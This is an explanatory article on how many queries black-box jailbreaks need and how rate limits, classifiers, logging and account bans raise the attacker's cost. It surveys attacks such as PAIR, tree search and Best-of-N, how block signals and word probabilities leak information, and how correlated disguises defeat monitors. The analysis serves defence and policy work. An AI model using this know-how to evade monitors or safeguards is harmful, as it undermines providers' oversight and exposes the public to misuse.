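# How many queries black-box jailbreaks need, and what rate limits and account bans cost the attacker

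## What happens when an attacker queries a guarded model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large AI models on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Customers type requests or have a program send them, and the company returns the model's answers. Because the models could help people do harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computers, the companies train them to refuse such requests and add further checks. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give the help anyway. Few people find one on the first attempt, so they send many requests. Each request costs money, takes time and leaves a record with a company that can close their account. Researchers disagree about how much protection these obstacles give.

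Suppose a publisher runs a reading assistant that will discuss any detective novel in its catalogue but should never reveal the culprit. A reader who chats with it on the publisher's website has black-box access: she sees her own messages and the assistant's answers and refusals, but not the system behind them, which is mostly the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the assistant without the publisher. Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse* that they could often also disable its filters by changing a few lines of code.

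An attacker who gets a forbidden answer by disguising her question has found a jailbreak. If the same disguise works for nearly every forbidden question, it is a universal jailbreak, which she can find once and reuse. Researchers define the term differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the test questions in one field. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) requires a mechanical recipe that turns any question into an input that gets the same answer an unguarded model would give. A trick that reliably works on five questions out of eight meets the first definition but not the second, so any claim about how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak depends on the definition used.

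Each message to the reading assistant is one target query. Many attacks also use a helper model to write or grade attempts. The attacker runs the helper separately, so the target's provider never sees those calls, but they still cost the attacker something. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts target and helper calls separately, and counts every answer the target generates as one call, even when several answers arrive in a single batch.

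### The route of one request

An attacker first needs an account. Providers typically ask for a name and a means of payment, and for some uses they also ask for proof of identity. Clymer and colleagues include an identity check among the defences of a hypothetical developer, to make it harder for a banned user to open a new account. The account's history can also change the model's answers. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. Two customers can therefore send the same words and get different results, so what an attacker learns from one account is a little less reliable on the next.

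The rate limit comes next, and it caps how many requests or how much text an account may send in a given time. The reading assistant might allow twenty questions an hour. According to *Rate limits*, Anthropic counts requests and tokens (the word fragments that models process) per minute for a whole organisation, not for each person in it. New customers may start with a lower allowance, and there is also a monthly spending cap. These limits apply regardless of what a request is about. A customer who goes over the limit gets an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait, and Anthropic's responses also include how much allowance remains and when it refills. The attacker therefore learns exactly how fast they can send requests, and the provider gets a count of traffic by organisation.

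A request within the limit then goes to a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. In the publisher's case, this might be a small model that scores each message for attempts to learn the ending. When the score is too high, the system stores a flag, a record that the classifier judged the message harmful, such as "message 14, asks for culprit". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* states that its checks run on every user request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models and cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results.

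Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system that takes less compute than screening all traffic with a large classifier. The first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a larger second stage. Because the first stage never refuses anything itself, it can flag exchanges on weaker evidence. In a later version, the first stage is a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no compute. When Anthropic tested that version on real traffic without letting it affect responses, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. Ordinary customers will rarely trip such a system, so someone who trips it forty times in an afternoon stands out.

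If the input passes, the model may still refuse because it was trained to. If it starts to answer, a classifier checks the answer too. Anthropic's earlier output classifier scored the answer alone, and testers found answers that looked innocent without the question. The newer design scores the answer together with the question, one batch of tokens at a time as the model produces them, so it can block an answer halfway through a sentence.

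What the attacker learns from a block depends on the provider. On Anthropic's service, a caller can tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal because the block carries a special refusal marker, while the refusal arrives as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The marked response usually also names the policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service likewise returns an error that names the category behind the block. Honest developers need this information to understand why a request failed, but an attacker can use it to learn which layer stopped the attempt. OpenAI's signals are vaguer. It may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, after which the answer either starts or never appears. The customer may also see a notice of the check, but OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity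 requests* cautions that the notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

Meanwhile, the provider logs the queries. By default, OpenAI stores prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, although approved business customers can have their content excluded. Anthropic used to allow some businesses a similar exemption on all its models. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them because, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations from consumer accounts for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

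Automated systems later search those logs for patterns across requests or accounts (batch-level monitoring), and in some cases a person reads the flagged material. The provider may then issue a warning, or suspend or ban an account, a user or a whole organisation. When a company builds a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI can't tell on its own which of the product's users sent a request, so it invites the company to attach a stable identifier to each user. OpenAI can then block one person without blocking the whole company.

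At this stage the attacker gets little feedback, and it comes late. A refusal arrives within seconds and concerns one input, whereas a warning email may arrive after many requests and may not identify which of them triggered it.

### Why one query is seldom enough

A black-box attacker cannot see why a model refused, so they can only change the input and try again. Even near-copies are worth sending, because a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer, and a model may respond differently to the same input if it is sent again. One well-known method does little more than send hundreds of slight variations of a single request until one succeeds.

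He and colleagues put the process into a formula. An attacker has $n$ harmful requests and may spend at most $B$ target queries on each; $B$ is the query budget. Write $y_{i,b}$ for the model's answer to the $b$-th attempt at request $x_i$, and let $G$ equal 1 if a judging model finds that the answer fulfils the request, and 0 if not. The attack success rate within the budget is then

$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1 \le b \le B} G(x_i, y_{i,b}).$$

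The maximum means that one success among $B$ attempts is enough, so the success rate can only rise as $B$ grows. Suppose each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working. The attacker would have succeeded on 2% of requests after one query, about 64% after 50, and about 87% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a clever attack learns from each refusal and some requests may never succeed, but this example shows why a success rate is nearly meaningless without the number of queries allowed. He et al. complain that most studies still leave that number out.

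The formula covers only the queries up to the first success, but an attacker with a real purpose keeps going. Search queries are those used to find a jailbreak, and use queries are those that then get harmful answers with it. In the reading assistant example, the reader's evening of failed disguises is search, and the hundred endings she then collects are use. If a jailbreak fits only one request, the attacker must search again for each new question. A universal jailbreak can be reused, so a search that took 5,000 queries averages 50 per question over 100 questions, or five over 1,000. The average falls only while the jailbreak keeps working. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, which would send the attacker back to searching.

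A jailbroken model also often gives worse answers, which counts of use queries don't reflect. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other. An attacker who isn't an expert may not notice which answers are wrong.

### The attacker's bill

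An attacker who works through a provider's service has to pay for queries, spend time waiting, replace banned accounts, and supply skilled labour.

An attacker pays the provider's ordinary charge for input and output text, and a failed query may or may not be free. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic charges for a request that its classifiers block before any output if the block concerns biology, building rival AI models or extracting the model's private reasoning. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attacks on its safeguards. It does not charge for equivalent blocks in cybersecurity, because as of September 2026 it bills only in categories where it has found that its classifiers seldom block innocent customers. Blocked requests in every category count toward the rate limit.

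Waiting time includes rate-limit pauses, delays while a provider runs extra checks, and temporary suspensions. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for suspensions over suspicious cybersecurity activity. A program can wait unattended, so an hour of waiting is usually less of a burden than an hour of thought. Replacing a banned account means passing any identity check again and perhaps starting over on a new customer's lower allowance. Skilled labour is the time people spend devising the attack, studying the refusals and judging the quality of the answers.

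Published studies usually count an attacker's queries without pricing them or measuring what else the attacker spends. *Fair ASR*, for example, cites rate limits and account suspension as reasons for counting target queries, but does not measure waiting time, lost accounts or wages. Cunningham and colleagues also record how many hours their testers reported spending. Clymer and colleagues propose to express everything in time, though they do not report results from a real service. Under their proposal, the developer would leave its testers' accounts open, tell them whenever a real user would have lost access, and add to their score the hours that a separate team needed to get past the identity check. A finding that an attack succeeds in twenty queries thus leaves most of the attacker's time and expense unknown. The attack may have taken an expert a month to devise, or a beginner may be able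 to copy it in a minute.

The burden that safeguards place on an attacker depends on the attacker's resources. Clymer and colleagues consider a lone novice, whom they define as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available, and ask whether safeguards take up enough of that person's time to make them give up. Fifty hours of failed attempts might end a novice's project, particularly if they do not know why the attempts fail. State-sponsored espionage campaigns, which Anthropic names along with data extortion among the patterns it keeps logs to find, have far more resources. A state service can assign the same fifty hours to salaried specialists, and the price of the queries would hardly show in its budget. It probably worries more about the logs, which could show the provider what the operation was after.

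## The main views on whether limits and bans stop attackers

When a jailbreak works on a provider's model, the provider can still try to catch the person who used it. People who work on AI misuse disagree about how much this helps, and the most optimistic of them bases his argument on a short calculation.

### Bans as a backstop for weak safeguards

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024) that companies could prevent catastrophic misuse even if their models stayed as easy to jailbreak as Claude 2 and GPT-4 were then. His main example is a small group without top experts that wants to build a biological weapon. He assumes the group would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, or at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. Each query gives the provider a chance to detect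 the misuse, and he writes that "we only have to catch one query to ban and prosecute a user".

Under his proposal, the company would strip dangerous biology from its ordinary model's training data and sell a biology-capable version through a separate service, at perhaps five times the price. Customers would have to submit something like a passport. Several different classifiers would score each exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious exchanges. Anyone they found working on a weapon would get a permanent ban and a referral to the FBI. Anyone who attempted a jailbreak would also get a permanent ban, and possibly a lawsuit.

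Suppose the monitoring catches each harmful query with probability $d$, independently of the others, and the project takes $n$ queries. Then

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1-(1-d)^n.$$

Greenblatt takes $d = 5\%$ and $n = 100$, which gives $1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$. A monitor that misses 19 harmful queries out of 20 would still catch nearly every attacker before they finished. He chose both numbers for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them:

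| Harmful queries needed | Caught if the monitor notices 1% | Caught if it notices 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For the 5% figure, Greenblatt assumes that experts can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. On a service with a million queries, of which 100 belong to an attacker, they would read 1,000 and find about five of the attacker's. The other 995 would come from innocent customers, so the reviewers would have to be careful about whom they banned. Biology students might be flagged often, and one reader of the post objected that they would move to a competitor with laxer rules, which gives companies a reason to be lenient. Reading every query isn't realistic for most companies. Another critic estimated that it would cost $6.25 a month for each $20 subscription, assuming 300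 queries a month per subscriber, 15 seconds to read each and wages of $5 an hour.

The plan is also less reliable against many attackers at once. If it stops 99.4% of groups, about one in 170 gets through, so at least one of 200 would probably succeed. To address this, Greenblatt would require the company to shut down the service or make the monitoring much more reliable once the FBI has more than three open investigations into suspected weapons projects on it. If the groups came one after another and the monitoring caught each of them promptly, the chance that any had succeeded before the fourth investigation opened would be only about 2%. If they all started in the same week, the rule might take effect too late.

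Anthropic adopted part of this reasoning for Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It therefore tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or "very expensive to produce", and uses monitoring to find and shut down the attacks that succeed. However, it does not seem to have had users' passports, which Greenblatt mentions. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals off the model, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

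### What the 99.4% takes for granted

The formula treats each query as having an independent 5% chance of detection. In practice, a disguise that gets past a monitor once will often get past it again. Suppose half of all attackers have a disguise that the monitor never detects, and the monitor catches the other half on one query in ten. The average detection rate is still 5%, but over 100 queries the monitor catches only half of the attackers. In the extreme case, where the monitor catches a given disguise either always or never and the average is still 5%, it catches 5% of attackers however many queries they send.

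Greenblatt says his plan would fail against a user who could jailbreak the model and get past the monitors every time. To prevent this, he proposes making the monitoring varied and partly random. Some classifiers would see only the question or only the answer, others would see a paraphrase or a text with pieces missing, and the company might run a random selection of them on each exchange. An input that fooled the system once would then face a different set of checks the next time.

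He also suggests having people read a random sample of queries. Disguising a query doesn't change its chance of being picked, so this restores independence, provided the reader recognises the harm. But it does little on its own. If reviewers read one random query in a thousand, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 10% chance of having any of them read. Reading a few queries from every customer, another option he mentions, would work better against an attacker who stays with one account.

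Greenblatt proposes a test that could check the independence assumption. A team of biology and AI experts who know the safeguards in outline would try to get 50 varied weapons-related queries past the system, and the company would pass only if the team had a very high probability of being caught. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of detecting each query would catch the team about 92% of the time. If the team escaped detection much more than 8% of the time, either the detection rate would be below 5% or the detections would be clustering on a few disguises.

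Another assumption is that the attacker needs many answers. Greenblatt concedes in a footnote that between one and 30 queries might be enough if a model occasionally gave very good high-level ideas, or pointed the user to the right source like a much better search engine. He doubts that this would help a weapons project much, but says that the disagreement may depend on this point. A commenter replied that a future model better than any human expert might make dangerous progress in a handful of answers. Such a model would also attract states, which have little reason to attack one that only matches the experts they can hire. Greenblatt answered that by then AI might already have transformed the world. The exception he made was for specialised systems that design proteins or viruses from start to finish. He found these "pretty scary" and would consider having a person screen every request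 to them.

Greenblatt's count of 100 queries also leaves out the failed attempts that an attacker without a working jailbreak must send first. He wants the monitors to look for those too. If finding the jailbreak took another 200 queries, a monitor with an independent 1% chance of catching the attacker on each query would succeed 95% of the time over all 300, compared with 63% over 100. His estimate therefore understates the chance of catching the attacker, unless the attacker found the jailbreak somewhere the provider couldn't see.

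Finally, for Greenblatt's plan to work, being caught has to end the attacker's whole project. If it ends only the account, an attacker with a 5% chance of detection per query would lose about five accounts over 100 queries. Replacing them would cost almost nothing if an email address were enough to sign up, but almost anyone would struggle to do it if each account required a passport and each detection led to an FBI referral. Most of the plan's deterrent therefore comes from the identity check and the police.

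He says much the same himself about cybercrime. Companies can't easily move hacking skills into a separate service, because their main models need to be good at programming. He writes that they may not be able to ban people effectively if they can't demand passports from everyone who uses those models, which may be the case. He worries less about this than he would in biology, because tens of thousands of people already hack for a living and AI mainly makes their labour cheaper. By his rough estimate, keeping the damage under $100 million might only require keeping criminal queries below 100,000 in total. The company could estimate the damage as it went along and bring in identity checks if the damage grew too large.

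### Organised attackers can pay

A well-funded group may see lost accounts as an ordinary expense. Greenblatt's arithmetic also works in the attacker's favor. In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, Goertzel reasons that each extra attempt also raises the chance that one gets through.

Both calculations can be right at once, because the attacker is in a race. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt produces a working jailbreak and $d$ the chance that it gets the account banned. When both are small, the chance of succeeding before the ban is roughly

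$$\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

With $s = 0.1\%$ and Greenblatt's $d = 5\%$, an attacker has about a 2% chance of success per account and would need around 50 accounts on average. If the provider noticed only 0.1% of attempts, the average would fall to two. Whether bans of this kind stop an attacker therefore depends on whether the attacker can get enough accounts. Anthropic has reported operators who ran networks of accounts, so 50 may be feasible for some attackers.

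On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing risks from its models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a personal account the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He counted jailbreak resistance as a partial success of the older policy because he thought Anthropic would have achieved less of it without the pressure of a written commitment.

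A commenter disagreed that this was worth listing as a success. He believed that basically any model could be jailbroken in about ten hours, a tiny part of the time it takes to build a biological weapon. Ten hours is 0.5% of a project that takes one person a year of full-time work, or about 2,000 hours. He thought there was at least a 75% chance that jailbreaking would remain no more than a moderate obstacle. He was talking about jailbreaks for particular questions, and noted that nobody had published an easy way to make a universal one and that the UK AI Security Institute's published procedure had taken many months to develop. But he thought a serious group wouldn't need a universal jailbreak, because it could do its own jailbreaking question by question.

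The replies disputed both the evidence and the unit of measurement. One respondent noted that a demonstration the commenter relied on involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's strengthened safeguards did not cover at the time. He guessed that comparable help with dangerous pathogens would be much harder to get, especially past the classifiers of 2026. One of the people behind the demonstration confirmed this. He added that his group had later bypassed the biology filters too, using a general method that took about 40 hours, and that Anthropic fixed the vulnerability after they reported it. Forty hours is still only 2% of a 2,000-hour project, so if hours are the right measure, the safeguards add little to the attacker's work even after this correction.

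Another reply made the more important point that hours may be the wrong thing to count. Even ten hours of work would involve many queries, which would make the attacker much easier to catch. If the attacker made 300 attempts in that time and a monitor had an independent 1% chance of noticing each one, it would have a 95% chance of catching the attacker before they had a jailbreak. The original commenter's argument is therefore strongest for a provider that notices very little or whose bans are easy to get around. He said he had spent only about five hours thinking about jailbreak resistance and might be wrong.

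Time measurements from professional testers are consistent with both views. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. One model took about ten minutes using an already public attack, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Within a single model, jailbreaks for biological misuse took around five hours and those for other harmful requests about ten minutes, because the company had concentrated its effort on biology. Davies attributes most of the improvement to targeted investment and sees little sign that models become hard to jailbreak simply by getting smarter.

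An organised group could spend seven hours, or seven hundred. But the testers had been doing this work for two years, so their times are a poor guide to how long a beginner would need. Davies calls time a pretty rough metric, and his figures don't include how many accounts a real attacker would have lost in the process.

### Limits meant for people with little skill or money

Some supporters of the safeguards mean them to stop novices rather than a well-run organisation. Karnofsky, for example, says Anthropic's jailbreak defences address the risk of AI helping novices to produce chemical and biological weapons. On that view, the ten-hour argument is about the wrong attacker.

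Readers generally took Anthropic's older policy to mean that, at higher levels of capability, the company would protect its weights from state-backed programmes and perhaps resist their jailbreaks too. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such robustness in that time unless the company paused development or prioritised security so heavily that the effect was much the same. He did not think Anthropic should slow down in this way on its own. He was also unsure whether the work on jailbreaks had been worth the effort.

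The same safeguards look considerably more effective against a novice. The novice with $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues describe can't hire Davies's team. A novice may also fail to notice wrong answers, and another participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's post suggested that an attacker might collect half a dozen wrong answers with no way to tell them apart. Each further attempt to check them would add to the provider's logs.

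Anthropic has tried to turn this way of thinking into a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The draft, published after Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, runs from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A technique that speeds up experts scores higher on the first measure than one that helps only novices. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for ease of obtaining it.

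A jailbreak's severity rating also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as severe, but it would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

The choice of standard mattered in June 2026, when, by Anthropic's account, the government restricted Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It also argued that recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, halt nearly all releases of leading models. It still trained a new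 classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

Judging limits by how well they stop novices is difficult because a novice can skip the search for a jailbreak if an expert posts a universal one online. The commenter who gave the ten-hour estimate granted that universal jailbreaks must be hard to develop, since otherwise people would have published them and everyone else would need almost no effort. Once a good one is public, the main obstacle for novices is how quickly the provider fixes it. Greenblatt suggests an automated system that reads jailbreak forums, tests what it finds and prepares new training data for the classifiers, with a person approving each change. A novice who used the published jailbreak before the fix would still have to get past the monitoring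 on every query.

### Protection that lasts only while the weights are secret

Rate limits, logs and bans work only if the attacker's queries pass through the provider. Greenblatt says his measures do nothing against misuse of openly released models. When a reader called this the hard part of the problem, he agreed that his plan assumes a company has kept its weights out of others' hands. Davies has seen much less progress in defending models whose weights attackers can change directly, since "they can remove any guardrails".

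Those who stress this point think companies and governments should worry more about theft and open release of model weights than about the ten-minute jailbreak. Karnofsky, who once pressed for protecting weights, still considers it extremely important but has become more pessimistic about achieving it. He says he now has a better sense of how difficult it is against the strongest attackers. Anthropic's security work came to focus on a few measures, including controls on how much data can leave its systems. Some people at the company thought the aim was to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

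People who doubt the danger of model theft often argue that an attacker has no need to steal a model if they can trick the public version into helping. This is fair while jailbreaks are easy, but it implies that better safeguards on the provider's service make theft more attractive. A group that can jailbreak the model in ten hours has little reason to steal the weights, while one that faces fifty lost accounts and a criminal investigation might consider it. It might also use a weaker model whose developer has released the weights.

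### Where the views part

Most of these disagreements come down to facts that somebody could measure:

- How many queries does an attacker need, both to find a jailbreak and to use it? Bans do well if the total runs to hundreds and badly if it is ten. A published universal jailbreak brings the search close to zero.
- How far do rate limits slow an attack down? They hardly figure in these arguments. Greenblatt's long list of measures contains no general rate limit, though he would pause customers who had many queries waiting for human review. A limit could still matter if it stretched an attack out long enough for the provider to notice it or fix the hole.
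- How many of the queries does the provider notice, and does it keep missing the same ones? Greenblatt's 5% is a supposition, and his result also needs the detections to be roughly independent.
- What does a ban cost the person banned? The answer could be anything from a new email address to a criminal investigation, and a group with money may be able to pay what a lone novice can't.
- How much of all this would an attacker save by holding the weights? The provider's monitoring and bans would be gone, but the attacker would have to get hold of a capable model and run it.

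## Queries needed to get past a model's own refusals

The idea that a jailbreak takes about twenty queries comes from a method called PAIR. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had a helper model write a disguised request, read the target's refusal and try again. This often worked in fewer than twenty target queries, whereas an earlier automated attack used about 256,000 per request and also needed the model's weights. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed that sending many random variations of a request also works. With up to 10,000 variations per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two results are hard to compare because the teams used different requests, models and stopping rules. More recent work gives every attack the same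 number of target queries and compares how well each one does.

### Eleven attacks with the same allowance

*Fair ASR*, published by He and colleagues in August 2026, is the fullest comparison of this kind. It tested eleven known attacks against five models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Each attack tried the same 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and could send the target model at most 100 queries per request. Refusals, blocked answers and warm-up queries all counted toward that limit. A separate model judged whether each answer fulfilled the request, and the attack moved on to the next request after its first success.

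Three of the attacks use a fixed set of hand-written templates, one is the random variation method of Hughes and colleagues, and the other seven use a helper model to write the attempts.

The study reports the success rate within $B$ queries, which is the ASR@$B$ defined earlier, and the average number of target queries. Let $c_i(B)$ be the number of queries an attack spends on request $x_i$. If the attack first succeeds on attempt $b$, then $c_i(B) = b$; if it never succeeds, $c_i(B) = B$. The average is

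$$\text{ATC}_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(B).$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on one request at the 4th query, on another at the 16th, and on a third not at all. With $B = 100$, the average is $(4+16+100)/3 = 40$. The failed request counts as 100 even though a million queries might not have been enough, so the average makes hard requests look easier than they are.

Averaged over the five models, the results spread widely:

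| Attack | Success within 100 queries | Average target queries |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a helper model | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| Best set of fixed templates (eight) | 90.7% | 8 at most |
| Random variation (Best-of-N) | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| Tree search with a helper model (TAP) | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| Weakest method with a helper model | 27.7% | 80.4 |

The rewriting method needs so few target queries partly because it sends most of its queries to a helper model instead. On the smaller Llama model, using a second test set of 100 requests, it passed 60% success with a single target query per request, but it called its helper about 17 times. PAIR needed an allowance of 13 target queries to reach the same level and called its helper only seven times. The helper in this experiment was a small open model, which anyone can run privately, so nobody could flag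 the attacker's calls to it.

Hand-written templates do something similar with human labour. On the smaller Llama model, one template succeeded on 62% of requests at the first query, more than PAIR or random variation achieved in ten. The query count leaves out the time someone spent writing that template.

The order of the attacks also changes with the allowance. He and colleagues tracked this on the second test set, again averaging over the five models:

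| Success within | 1 query | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Tree search | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Random variation | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Iterative refinement | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Iterative refinement is slightly ahead of random variation at five queries but 24 points behind at 100. Tree search also leads early and falls behind later. A provider that closed accounts after five suspicious queries would therefore worry about different attacks than one that allowed 100.

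Random variation keeps improving for a long time, but slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that its success rate after $N$ variations roughly follows

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Every tenfold increase in $N$ divides the left-hand side by the same number. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success was 41% after 100 variations and 78% after 10,000, so the curve gives about 62% after 1,000 and, if it continued, about 88% after 100,000. The team tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 variations and predicting the result at 10,000, and for text their average error was 4.4 percentage points. For the defender, the slow growth means that a cap has to be tight to matter. Cutting an attacker from 10,000 queries to 100 removes only about half of the successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

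### The cost of one success

An attack that averages few queries per attempt may still need many queries per success if it often fails. A fairer measure is the total number of queries divided by the number of successes, which equals the average number of queries per attempt divided by the success rate.

PAIR averaged 29.2 queries on GPT-4o and succeeded on 78.5% of requests. Over 200 requests, that makes 5,840 queries for 157 successes, or

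$$\frac{29.2}{0.785} \approx 37$$

queries per successful jailbreak. Random variation averaged 64.2 queries and succeeded on 54.5%, which comes to $64.2/0.545 \approx 118$. The rewriting method needed about four. These prices don't carry over from one model to another. On the larger gpt-oss model, PAIR's rises to 258, while random variation's falls to 86.

The same calculation gives much higher query counts for PAIR than those originally published. Chao and colleagues averaged the queries over successful runs only, and let each failed run continue to 90 queries. Their average for GPT-4 was 23.7, but PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests, so including the failures brings the total to about 121 queries per success. For an early Claude model, PAIR succeeded on only 3% of requests, which raises the count from the published 13.7 to about 2,900.

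*Break Me If You Can* (2026) uses a different count, which includes some calls to helper models. It reports 35.3 queries per success for PAIR, 26.4 for tree search and 7.9 for its own method. The PAIR figure is close to the 37 calculated above for GPT-4o only by coincidence.

The number of queries per success also depends on how soon the attacker gives up. With up to 100 queries per request, PAIR used about 101 queries per success on the second test set. If the attacker had abandoned every request after five queries, the success rates in the table imply between 14 and 17 queries per success, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones use up the rest of the allowance. Giving up early suits someone who wants any 50 abusive messages out of a thousand possible ones, but not someone who needs a particular step of a particular procedure. For the latter, an average over easy and hard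 requests is not much of a guide.

This many queries cost little money. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of running their method with 100 variations on GPT-4o at $9, for a success rate of about 50%. However, when they sent a successful input again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so repeating even a known success would take around five queries.

### What each answer reveals

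PAIR uses information from each refusal, but random variation does not. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin tried to measure how much an attacker can learn from one reply. They treat the attack as an attempt to find out a hidden fact $T$, such as whether an input will succeed, from a signal $Z$, which is whatever the service returns. The signal may be the answer alone, or it may include the probabilities the model assigned to each word or the reasoning it wrote before answering. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the average number of bits of information about $T$ that the attacker gets from one reply. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

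Their argument has three steps:

1. To be wrong with probability no more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker must gather about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits.
2. One query supplies at most $I$ bits, so $N$ queries supply at most $N \cdot I$.
3. The attacker therefore needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}.$$

For a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$. The attack takes about 660 queries if each reply reveals a hundredth of a bit, and about 330 if each reveals two hundredths. Kaneko and Baldwin also show that an attacker who adds up the evidence from each reply and stops once it is strong enough can succeed with close to this many queries.

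The paper presents the formula as a strict minimum, but it can't be one when replies reveal a lot. A reply that fully settled a yes-or-no question would carry one bit, and the attacker would need only one such reply, yet the formula gives seven. It works better as a rule for weak signals, where halving the information in each reply roughly doubles the number of queries the attacker needs.

The experiments support that rule for attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models, with up to 2,000 queries per attempt. Under the rule, a log-log plot of queries against information should have a slope of −1, and the measured slopes for the adaptive attacks were between −0.97 and −1.03. The rule did not hold for attacks that only paraphrased the request without using the replies, where the slopes ranged from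 −0.32 to 0.26.

Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Also seeing word probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and adding the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. These figures come from the paper's summary and may slightly overstate the benefit of hiding both signals, since the results section describes the effect of revealing them as roughly tenfold. A tenfold increase in queries would still make attackers much easier to catch. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of flagging each query, going from 30 queries to 300 raises the attacker's risk of being caught from 26% to 95%.

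Secrecy is much less effective against random variation, because the attacker only needs to recognise a success. A provider also cannot hide the answer itself, and attackers are getting better at reading answers. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a grading model that scores several qualities of each answer instead of giving one overall mark. With ten target queries per request, their attack succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 67% for tree search and 39% for PAIR. Some of that lead may come from other parts of their method.

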